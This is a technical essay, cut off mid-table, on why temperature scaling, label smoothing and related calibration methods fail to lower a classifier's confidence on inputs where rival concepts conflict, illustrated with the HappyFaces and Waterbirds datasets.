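# Why temperature scaling, label smoothing and mixup do not signal concept ambiguity

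## What would it mean for a classifier to signal that its concept is ambiguous?

Concept ambiguity arises in machine learning when the data used to train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) fit two or more concepts equally well, and those concepts give different answers on some later inputs. The HappyFaces images are a simple case. Every training picture shows either a smiling face with HAPPY written across it, labeled "happy", or an unsmiling face with SAD written across it, labeled "sad". A neural network can sort these pictures perfectly by the mouth, the lettering, or a blend of the two. But the mouth and the lettering indicate different labels for a smiling face with SAD written across it.

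The training data do not determine the right label for this picture. It is "happy" if the people who built the classifier wanted it to detect emotions, and "sad" if they wanted it to read captions. The natural way to warn them of this ambiguity is through the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. If confidence were near one half on this picture and near 1 on ordinary pictures, a person would know to step in. Networks often give no such warning, and their confidence stays high. Engineers already have four popular techniques for correcting overconfident networks (temperature scaling, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup), so it is reasonable to hope that one of them would provide the warning.

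Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the wider problem "model splintering". *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2020 post by Armstrong. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that a model splinters when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. Concept extrapolation repairs this by extending the old concept sensibly to the new situation. The toy example of smiling and unsmiling faces is also Armstrong's.

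*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives a less artificial example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths. *Concept Extrapolation* argues that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features that can stop occurring together.

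An *agreement input* is one that the rival concepts label the same way, such as a smiling face marked HAPPY. A *conflict input* is one that they label differently, such as a smiling face marked SAD. Confounding is *complete* when the rival concepts give the same label to every training example, as in HappyFaces, and *partial* when they give different labels to a few training examples.

These definitions assume a list of rival concepts, and people partly choose what goes on it. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of pictures that show one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But every curve of every digit would also distinguish the zeros from the ones, so the pictures contain hundreds of usable features. Which features matter depends on which ones stop predicting the same label in later data.

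### Waterbirds

HappyFaces is tidy and artificial. Researchers more often use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built from photographs in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background, so bird type and background are two rival concepts that are partially confounded. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives the exact counts.

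| Bird and background | Kind of input | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | agreement | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | conflict | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | conflict | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | agreement | 1,057 | 642 |

Only 240 of the 4,795 training images are conflict inputs, compared with half of the test images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test images it scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average is so high because they weighted the groups by their share of the training set, so the conflict groups got only a twentieth of the weight.

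*AIM* (2025) describes a harsher variant called Waterbirds-100%, in which every training bird stands on its matching background. Bird and background are then completely confounded, so the labels provide no basis for choosing the bird over the background.

### From logits to confidence

A classifier arrives at its confidence in a few steps. The network first computes a score for each class, called a *logit*. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

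$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a face gets a logit of 4 for "happy" and 1 for "sad". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the probability of "happy" is 54.6/57.3, or 0.95, and the classifier predicts "happy" with that confidence. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, here 3. We can treat that difference as a single logit whose sign determines the class and whose size determines the confidence.

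Training adjusts the network to reduce the *cross-entropy* loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the face above has the label "happy", the loss is about 0.05. If the label is "sad", it is about 3.05, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss. Even when the prediction is correct, the loss never quite reaches zero. Raising the single logit from 3 to 6 increases the confidence from 0.95 to 0.998 and reduces the loss from 0.05 to 0.0025. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) connects this to overconfidence: once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident.

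Expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the network's outputs match the true probabilities of the labels, as Guo and colleagues note. But the expectation is taken over the training inputs. Under complete confounding, these include no smiling face marked SAD, so no term in the training loss measures the output for one. The network's output for such a picture is a by-product of how it learned to handle the others.

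### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Nobody can check this exactly from a finite number of predictions, so the usual practice is to sort them into bins of similar confidence. A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence; a calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to a single number. If bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $n$ predictions, then

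$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is their average confidence.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6, and gets 48 of the first group (80%) and 24 of the second (60%) right. The second group lies on the diagonal and the first falls 0.1 below it, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Real networks can do much worse. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes.

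The four techniques address this gap in different ways. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which is fitted on held-out data after training. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes it as arguably the most common calibration method. Label smoothing moves a little probability in the training targets from the correct class to the others, so that the network aims for, say, 95% "happy" instead of 100%. Focal loss changes the loss function so that examples the network already classifies with high probability count for less. Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of pairs of images and averages their labels in the same proportions.

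A classifier's calibration on agreement inputs does not show how confident it will be on conflict inputs. For example, one HappyFaces network might read only the word and classify a smiling face marked SAD with confidence 0.99, while another might combine mouth and word and have confidence 0.5 on the same picture. If both are right with confidence 0.99 on agreement inputs, their reliability diagrams for those inputs are identical. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the general point in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that if several functions all fit the training distribution, we cannot distinguish them by their predictions on fresh samples from that distribution.

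Including a few conflict inputs in the data does not fix this. Suppose an imaginary Waterbirds classifier ignores the bird and reports how often each bird type appeared on that background in training. On land it predicts "landbird" with confidence 0.984, because 3,498 of the 3,554 land images show landbirds. On water it predicts "waterbird" with confidence 0.852. On data with the training mixture this classifier is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, yet it predicts "landbird" with the same 0.984 confidence for a waterbird in a forest as for a landbird in a forest. On the test images, where the mixture is different, it is right 78% of the time on land and 22% of the time on water, and its ECE rises to about 0.42. Guo and colleagues state that the calibration methods they study assume training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, and that assumption fails here.

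### The test for a signal

Calibration is therefore the wrong measure of whether a classifier signals ambiguity. It also requires a correct answer, and a smiling face marked SAD doesn't have one until somebody decides what the classifier is for. (Sagawa and colleagues made that decision for Waterbirds by making the bird the target.) A better test uses only confidence and doesn't require that decision. A technique signals ambiguity if it gives conflict inputs lower confidence *relative to* agreement inputs.

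Two numbers measure how well confidence separates agreement inputs from conflict inputs. The first is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn agreement input gets higher confidence than a randomly drawn conflict input, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The second is the percentage of conflict inputs that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of agreement inputs pass. This is closer to how someone would use the warning in practice, because in *selective classification* the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and hands the remaining inputs to someone else. The percentage is about 95% if confidence carries no information about conflict, and zero if separation is complete.

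Lowering confidence on every input does not signal ambiguity. If a technique lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 on agreement and conflict inputs alike, the network's ECE may well improve, but a person watching for low confidence still cannot pick out the ambiguous pictures. Both measures depend only on how confidence ranks the inputs, so uniform softening does not change them. They also stay the same if conflict inputs of the same kinds become more common, whereas the ECE can change a great deal, as the background classifier showed.

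Ranking inputs by confidence is an established idea. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the highest softmax probability to separate correct predictions from mistakes, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They also warned that this probability is misleading on its own, which is a good reason to compare it across inputs.

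On Waterbirds, a classifier can have an AUROC above 0.5 without signalling ambiguity. The background classifier ignores the birds, but its AUROC on the test set is about 0.78 because it is less confident on water than on land, and most of the conflict images in the test set are landbirds on water. Among images that share a background, its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A technique should therefore be judged by whether it improves on the AUROC of the same network trained without it, and ideally by whether the improvement holds within each background.

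Label noise can also look like conflict. A noisy label is a wrong label on an input that has a right one. Waterbirds contains some. According to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the original script searched for the letters "tern" anywhere in a species' name, so it labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Asgari and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, had already found mislabelled landbirds and released a corrected dataset, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species were affected. Correcting the labels removes these errors, but it would not determine whether a network trained on Waterbirds-100% should classify by the bird or the background.

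An unfamiliar input is unlike anything in the training data, as a photograph of a lorry would be for the HappyFaces network, whereas a conflict input combines familiar parts in a new way. Softmax confidence often responds to unfamiliarity. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published AUROC figures for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and most are around 0.9 or higher. Softmax confidence is unlikely to work as well on conflict inputs, because for a network that relies only on the word, a smiling face marked SAD is an ordinary "sad" picture. Methods that do respond to the conflict, such as training several classifiers to disagree, need more than the labelled pictures.

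## Can temperature scaling single out inputs on which the concepts conflict?

Temperature scaling leaves the trained network alone and adjusts only the last step, in which softmax turns logits into probabilities. Guo and colleagues popularised it in 2017. They divide every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, so that the confidence becomes

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

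A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. The face with logits 4 and 1 had a confidence of 0.95. With $T=3$, the difference between its logits shrinks from 3 to 1, and its confidence falls to 0.73. As $T$ grows, confidence approaches one divided by the number of classes, and as $T$ shrinks towards zero, confidence approaches 1. Dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change which is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

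Guo and colleagues choose $T$ by finding the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on labelled examples that the network did not train on. This search over a single number takes a fraction of a second. To their surprise, it cut the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried fitting a separate multiplier for each class, and the multipliers came out nearly equal, so one number was enough to correct nearly all of the miscalibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a network after training.

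*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. One possible fault he described was that the probabilities "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". A temperature can correct that fault, or the opposite one of varying too much, but it can't change the pattern itself, which it would have to do to signal ambiguity.

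### With two classes, the order never changes

The proof is short. With two classes, let $z$ be the single logit, whose sign determines the class. The confidence after scaling is

$$c_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|/T}}.$$

If two inputs have $|z_1| > |z_2|$, then $|z_1|/T > |z_2|/T$ for every positive $T$. Since $c_T$ increases with $|z|/T$, the first input has the higher confidence at every temperature. Inputs with equal $|z|$ have equal confidence at every temperature. Scaling therefore moves the 95% threshold but leaves the same inputs above it. Both measures of separation, the AUROC and the percentage of conflict inputs that pass the threshold, stay the same.

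Temperature scaling doesn't soften confidence uniformly, so it can widen the gap between two inputs without making them easier to separate with a threshold. Suppose a network gives an agreement input a logit of 6 and a conflict input a logit of 3. Their confidences are 0.998 and 0.953, a difference of less than 0.05. At $T=3$ they become 0.88 and 0.73, a difference of 0.15. Someone who compared average confidences might conclude that scaling had picked out the conflict, but a threshold of 0.8 at $T=3$ accepts exactly the same inputs as a threshold of about 0.985 before scaling. If the network uses only the word, so that both inputs get a logit of 6, no temperature will separate them.

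Rounding creates one small practical exception. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, so inputs with different logits can tie. Scaling breaks such ties, but ranking the inputs by their logits would too.

### What sets the temperature

For a held-out example, let $m$ be the size of the logit, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The cross-entropy after scaling is $\log(1+e^{-m/T})$. Lowering $T$ reduces this loss on every correct prediction and increases it on every mistake. The best $T$ balances these two effects, so it depends on how often the network is right on the held-out data and how large its logits are when it is right and when it is wrong. Mattei and Loureiro describe this balance as the point where the average loss equals the loss expected if the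 model's probabilities were true.

Suppose a HappyFaces network gives every agreement picture a logit of size 6 and one conflict picture a logit of size 3. All the held-out pictures are agreement inputs, and the network classifies some share of them correctly, perhaps missing a few because the images are blurred. The best temperature then makes the network's confidence on agreement inputs equal to its held-out accuracy.

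| Held-out accuracy | Best $T$ | Confidence on agreement pictures | Confidence on the conflict picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before scaling) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 90% | 2.73 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 1.31 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 99.9% | 0.87 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| 100% | approaches 0 | approaches 1 | approaches 1 |

The conflict picture and the network are the same in every row, but the confidence on that picture ranges from 0.75 to 1 because the accuracy on other pictures differs. Under complete confounding, this dependence is unavoidable, because held-out data drawn in the same way as the training data contain no conflict inputs.

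The bottom row matters most here, since HappyFaces is easy enough that a network might well classify every held-out picture correctly. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the loss then keeps falling as $T$ shrinks, so the best temperature is in effect zero. They give two possible explanations for the perfect accuracy. The held-out set may be too small to contain a mistake, in which case scaling artificially increases overconfidence, or the rule connecting inputs to labels may have no exceptions, in which case scaling corrects an underconfident network. The second, more benign explanation fits HappyFaces, because the rule has no exceptions among agreement pictures. But the same tiny $T$ also drives confidence to 1 on every conflict picture whose logit isn't exactly zero. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard. That would set $T$ to 1 for this network,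 so scaling would have no effect.

Real systems show the same dependence on accuracy. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) studied a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. On a set of unfamiliar questions, it was right about a quarter of the time, though most of its confidences were very high. They applied temperature scaling, choosing $T$ to minimise ECE instead of cross-entropy. Every confidence then lay between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. When they resampled the tuning data so that 90% of the answers were right, the fitted temperature was low, even though only 10% of the test answers were right.

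Adding conflict inputs to the held-out data changes $T$, but the same $T$ still applies to every input. The imaginary Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background is already calibrated on the training mixture, so fitting $T$ on held-out data from that mixture gives $T = 1$, which leaves confidence unchanged. If we instead fit $T$ on data like the test set, where half the images are conflict inputs, the best value is about 7.5. Confidence drops to 0.63 on land backgrounds and 0.56 on water backgrounds, and the ECE falls from 0.42 to 0.24. But the classifier still gives a waterbird in a forest the same confidence as a landbird in a forest.

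### A test on content moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested temperature scaling on six general-purpose open-weight language models from earlier generations. Hu combined seven safety benchmarks into a single task, in which a model either flags content as unsafe or does not, and collected about 1,400 items with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. Each model's logit for "flag" came from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this over 20 random splits.

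All six models were overconfident. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Scaling did not change the order of the items by confidence or the rates of false alarms and misses, so a human would still review the same items. At any temperature, if a reviewer takes the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B is least confident, the error rate on the other half is 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items.

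Llama flagged 85% of the benign content. Its confidence was well calibrated on harmful items (ECE 0.03) but badly calibrated on benign ones (ECE 0.73). A reviewer would want lower confidence only on the false alarms, but temperature scaling divides every logit by 9, which also lowers confidence on the correct flags.

Hu's study sorts items by whether the model was right, not by whether two concepts conflict, but some of the items do look like conflict inputs. In one, the writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing, and Llama and Mistral-7B both flagged it. A model that confused "mentions a minority group" with "attacks a minority group" would make this mistake, although Hu did not test whether that was the cause. If it was, temperature scaling would not change the item's place in the review queue.

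### Three or more classes

The proof above relies on there being only one logit per input. With more classes the order across inputs can change, as Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on when classifiers should abstain. Let $d_j$ be the distance by which class $j$ trails the top class. Then confidence is

$$c_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one. Rabanser gives an example with three classes in which two inputs change places.

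| | Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second input | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the first input, two classes have logits 1 below the top logit. In the second, one class is only 0.1 below and another is 3 below. The model is more confident on the first input at low temperatures, where the gap to the nearest class matters most. The average gap matters most at high temperatures, so confidence is then higher on the second input, whose average gap is 1.55 compared with 1 for the first. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.7 and doesn't switch back at higher temperatures.

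Nothing in the formula makes this reordering push conflict inputs down in particular, because it contains only the distances between logits, not whether they came from two features that agree or two that clash. If a network relies on the word alone, a conflict input has the same logits as an ordinary picture with that word, and the two stay tied at every temperature. If the network does combine the features, the reordering may even move conflict inputs up. If HappyFaces had a third class, "angry", a smiling face marked SAD would give "happy" and "sad" similar logits and leave "angry" far behind. This is the pattern of Rabanser's second input, whose rank rises when someone raises the temperature to correct overconfidence. A temperature below 1 would have the opposite effect, but the fitting procedure chooses one only when the network is underconfident on the held-out data.

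Rabanser argues that swaps are rare because they require finely matched logits. This argument seems insufficient, since the order stays reversed beyond the single temperature at which the two curves cross. Rabanser's measurements are better evidence, because they show that temperature scaling barely changed how well confidence ranked right predictions above wrong ones.

Reordering can be useful for other purposes. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*, wanted a classifier to output a short list of labels that very probably includes the right one. They point out that scaling can move one input's second-choice label above another input's labels in the ranking, and they found that scaling shortened their lists. But they ranked the probabilities of all labels, not just the confidence in the top one.

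Even with two classes, Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, can change how pictures rank by confidence. It multiplies the logit by one fitted number and then adds another, and temperature scaling is the special case in which the added number is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes. Adding a positive number to the logit for "happy" raises confidence in "happy" predictions and lowers it in "sad" ones, apart from borderline pictures that switch class. The change in confidence therefore depends on the predicted class, and it doesn't single out conflict pictures because they can be in either class.

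### Temperatures that depend on the input

A more promising idea is to let the temperature vary by input. Mattei and Loureiro mention several methods in which a second neural network outputs a temperature for each input. The confidence becomes $1/(1+e^{-|z|/T(x)})$, so the order of inputs by confidence can change even with two classes. Suppose the second network output 1 for ordinary pictures and 20 for smiling faces marked SAD. A logit of 6 would then give a confidence of 0.998 on the ordinary pictures and 0.57 on the smiling faces, which is the signal we want.

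It is hard to get a network to learn this. On held-out data without conflict inputs, that temperature network and one that outputs 1 for every picture produce identical confidences and therefore identical losses, so the fitting procedure does not favor the first. Fitting might still produce something like it if the network happened to give high temperatures to unusual combinations, but that would be a by-product of the network's architecture and training.

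Suppose the held-out data include labelled conflict pictures, and the classifier uses only the word. If people labelled these pictures by facial expression, the classifier gets all of them wrong. A positive temperature cannot reverse a prediction, so the best the temperature network can do is output a huge value for these pictures and lower the classifier's confidence to one half, which would be a real warning. If people labelled the pictures by the word instead, the classifier gets all of them right, and the temperature network learns to make it *more* confident on them. So the method would detect error, warning of the conflict only when the classifier used the concept that the labellers did not want. It would detect ambiguity only if the labels themselves were mixed.

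The temperature network also needs information about both features. If its only input is the classifier's logit, it must give the same temperature to all pictures with the same logit. When the classifier uses only the word, those pictures include both agreement and conflict pictures. The network would need as input either the picture itself or the output of an earlier stage of the classifier that still carries information about the mouth.

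Held-out data with the Waterbirds training mixture would give a temperature network a few conflict inputs to learn from. Waterbirds-100% would give it none.

### Why overlapping classes are a different problem

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) contains a theorem that looks relevant here, about the failure of temperature scaling when classes share some of their inputs. In the paper's simplest example, each input is a point on a line and each of $k$ classes occupies an interval of length 1. The intervals come in pairs that lie far from each other. The two intervals in a pair start a distance $\alpha$ apart, so they overlap over a length of $1-\alpha$. A point in an overlap belongs to each of the two classes with probability one half.

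They assume that the network has fitted its training data with high confidence, as large networks usually do, and that its logits change little close to a training point. Where two classes overlap, training points of both lie side by side. Near each point, the network is confident in that point's class, although the right answer is 50-50. Raising the temperature reduces this confidence, but training has pushed the logits of all the wrong classes down to similar levels. The probability removed from the predicted class therefore spreads over all $k-1$ other classes instead of going to the one real alternative. With 100 classes, scaling can move a confident prediction towards 1% for each class, when the right answer is 50% for each of two classes and 0% for the rest.

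Chidambaram and Ge measure the error by the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from true ones. They prove that, with many classes, this error is at least of the order of

$$(1-\alpha-1/k)\,\log k,$$

even if someone chooses $T$ with full knowledge of the true probabilities. For a fixed amount of overlap this grows with the number of classes at the same rate as the error of random guessing. The theorem is about large $k$. With two classes, spreading the probability evenly gives the right answer inside the overlap, though it spoils the predictions outside it. In experiments with two overlapping clouds of points, Chidambaram and Ge still found that temperature scaling did worse as the overlap grew.

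With both overlapping classes and concept ambiguity, a single temperature cannot be right for two kinds of input that need different treatment. But where classes overlap, the training data contain evidence of the uncertainty, because similar inputs appear with different labels. A better training method can learn from them that the answer is 50-50, and Chidambaram and Ge prove that a modified form of mixup does so. Under complete confounding, a smiling face marked SAD has no such neighbours with mixed labels. Its uncertainty isn't due to chance either, because the label is always "happy" once someone decides that the classifier is for emotions. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it averages the error over inputs that occur in the data, and the conflict inputs have zero weight in that average.

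## What does label smoothing do to confidence, and on which inputs?

Label smoothing changes the network itself during training, so it can change how inputs rank by confidence even with only two classes, where temperature scaling cannot. Whether the change would help detect conflict depends on which inputs lose the most confidence.

### The smoothed target

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing to keep image networks from becoming too confident about their training labels. An ordinary training target gives probability 1 to the labelled class and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing takes a fraction $\alpha$ of that probability, the smoothing strength, and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

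$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The loss is the cross-entropy against this softer target, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$.

With two classes and a strength of 0.1, the target is 0.95 for the labelled class and 0.05 for the other. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these numbers, which happens at a logit of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94. If $z$ is the logit in favour of the labelled class, the loss simplifies to

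$$\log(1+e^{-z}) + \frac{\alpha}{2}z.$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as $z$ grows. The second rises steadily and eventually outweighs that fall. Without smoothing, raising the logit from 3 to 6 cuts the loss from 0.05 to 0.0025. With smoothing, the same change increases the loss from 0.20 to 0.30, so minimizing the loss no longer pushes the logit ever higher.

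Label smoothing improves calibration. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 and found that a smoothing strength of 0.05 reduced its expected calibration error from 0.150 to 0.024, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.021. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) recommends label smoothing for language models trained to follow instructions, although it works less well in models with large vocabularies.

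### Every picture gets the same softening

Szegedy and colleagues describe the distribution they mix into the target as "independent of the training example". A smiling face marked HAPPY therefore gets a target of 0.95 for "happy" whether the grin is broad or faint and the lettering bold or smudged. The target also carries no information about which concept produced the label. Someone labelling the picture by its mouth and someone labelling it by its caption would both write "happy", and smoothing turns both labels into 0.95.

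Suppose a very simple network's logit for "happy" is $am + bw$, where $m$ is +1 for a smiling mouth and −1 for an unsmiling one, and $w$ is +1 for HAPPY and −1 for SAD. Under complete confounding, $m$ and $w$ are equal on every training picture, so the loss depends only on $a+b$ and is lowest when $a+b = 2.94$.

| What the network uses | $a$ | $b$ | Confidence on training pictures | Output for a smiling face marked SAD |
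|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0 | 2.94 | 0.95 | "sad", 0.95 |
| Mostly the word | 0.94 | 2.00 | 0.95 | "sad", 0.74 |
| Both equally | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.95 | tie, 0.50 |
| Mouth only | 2.94 | 0 | 0.95 | "happy", 0.95 |

All four networks have the same training loss, so smoothing does not favor the third, the only one whose prediction for the conflict picture is completely uncertain. Smoothing determines the sum of the two weights but not how that sum is divided between them.

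Confidence can also exceed 0.95 on conflict pictures. A network with $a=-1$ and $b=3.94$ fits the training pictures just as well, but it would classify the smiling face marked SAD as "sad" with confidence 0.993, higher than on any picture it trained on. That network is unlikely to arise, but no term in the loss rules it out, because under complete confounding the loss includes no conflict pictures.

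Smoothing might still influence which of these networks training produces. In *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on completely confounded Waterbirds. Smoothing with a strength of 0.2 raised its accuracy on conflict inputs from 38.5% to 43.5%, but they did not report its confidence.

### A perfectly fitted network keeps the old order

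Under partial confounding, some conflict inputs do contribute to the loss, and label smoothing softens their labels by the same amount as all the others. If we train the imaginary background-only Waterbirds classifier with a smoothing strength of 0.1, its best output is 0.9 times the old probability plus 0.05. Its confidence falls from 0.984 to 0.936 on land backgrounds and from 0.852 to 0.817 on water backgrounds. The images stay in the same order by confidence, so the AUROC does not change.

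The same holds for any number of classes $K$. If the most likely class has true probability $t$, a perfectly fitted network trained with smoothing gives it $(1-\alpha)t+\alpha/K$, which increases with $t$. The softening is then uniform in the sense that it lowers confidence without changing how inputs rank by confidence.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, point out that this argument assumes the network has learned the true probabilities equally well on every input. Real networks fit some inputs much better than others, and in them the order does change, mostly for the worse.

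### The push on the top logit

Xia and colleagues explain the change through gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. Let $p_k$ be the network's probability for class $k$ and $t_k$ the true probability. The gradient is $p_k - t_k$ without smoothing and $p_k - (1-\alpha)t_k - \alpha/K$ with it. The difference between the two is the extra push that smoothing adds:

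$$\alpha\left(t_k - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

A positive value pushes the logit down. The top logit largely determines the confidence, and for that logit $t_k$ is the true probability that the prediction is right. So smoothing pushes the top logit down most when the network is probably right. When the network is probably wrong, smoothing barely lowers the top logit or even raises it.

Suppose a two-class network predicts with confidence 0.9 and the smoothing strength is 0.1. If the prediction is certainly right, the ordinary gradient for the top logit is −0.10, which would raise that logit further, and smoothing weakens it to −0.05. If the prediction is certainly wrong, the ordinary gradient is 0.90 and smoothing reduces it to 0.85, so training still corrects the mistake, but slightly less strongly. With 1,000 classes the two changes are much less equal in size, because smoothing changes the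 gradient by 0.0999 on a right prediction and by −0.0001 on a wrong one.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *MaxSup* by analysing the loss. In the two-class formula above, smoothing adds $\alpha z/2$, which penalises a large logit for the labelled class. When the network misclassifies an example, $z$ is negative, and the same term lowers the loss further as $z$ becomes more negative. Zhou and colleagues call this "error amplification" and propose penalising the top logit instead of the labelled one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this change raised the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 75.91% to 76.12%. The two penalties are identical on examples the network already classifies correctly, so on HappyFaces they would differ only until the network had learned the training set.

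The effect on conflict inputs depends on the kind of confounding. Once a HappyFaces network classifies every training picture correctly, each picture gets the same extra push of 0.05, and conflict pictures get none because the training set doesn't contain any. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background is right about most agreement images early in training and wrong about many of the 240 conflict images. Smoothing then pushes the top logit down on the agreement images it gets right and slightly up on the conflict images it gets wrong, which is the opposite of the signal we want. This imbalance disappears on the training images once the network has memorised the exceptions, as the network of Sagawa and colleagues did, but it may still affect how the network handles new images. This is a deduction from the formula, since Xia and colleagues sorted predictions by whether they were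 right and did not study rival concepts.

Xia and colleagues tried making $\alpha$ negative, which might reverse the imbalance, but could not get training runs stable enough to test it. Other researchers had already proposed negative values for training on noisy labels. At $\alpha = -0.1$, the two-class target is 1.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other. No probability can match that target, and the loss falls without limit as the logit grows.

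### Photographs and sketches

Xia and colleagues trained networks from scratch with simple recipes, changing only the strength of label smoothing. They avoided mixup because it also alters the labels. On ImageNet, smoothing lowered the error rate slightly but made confidence worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones, and stronger smoothing worsened it further. A user who would tolerate only 1% error among accepted predictions could accept almost none from the smoothed networks. In a street scene, a smoothed network confidently labelled part of a pavement as road, while an unsmoothed network made the same mistake with much lower confidence.

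Xia and colleagues also found the pattern in two-class problems, including film reviews and customer records, where they used a smoothing strength of 0.6. The effect was weaker on the customer records, and they warn that their estimates there are imprecise because the networks made few errors.

They then added inputs that the networks had learned less well, combining 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet-Sketch. They examined the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence. These are their figures for ResNet-50.

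| Smoothing strength | Sketches among the top 10% | Error rate on those sketches | Error rate on the photographs in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
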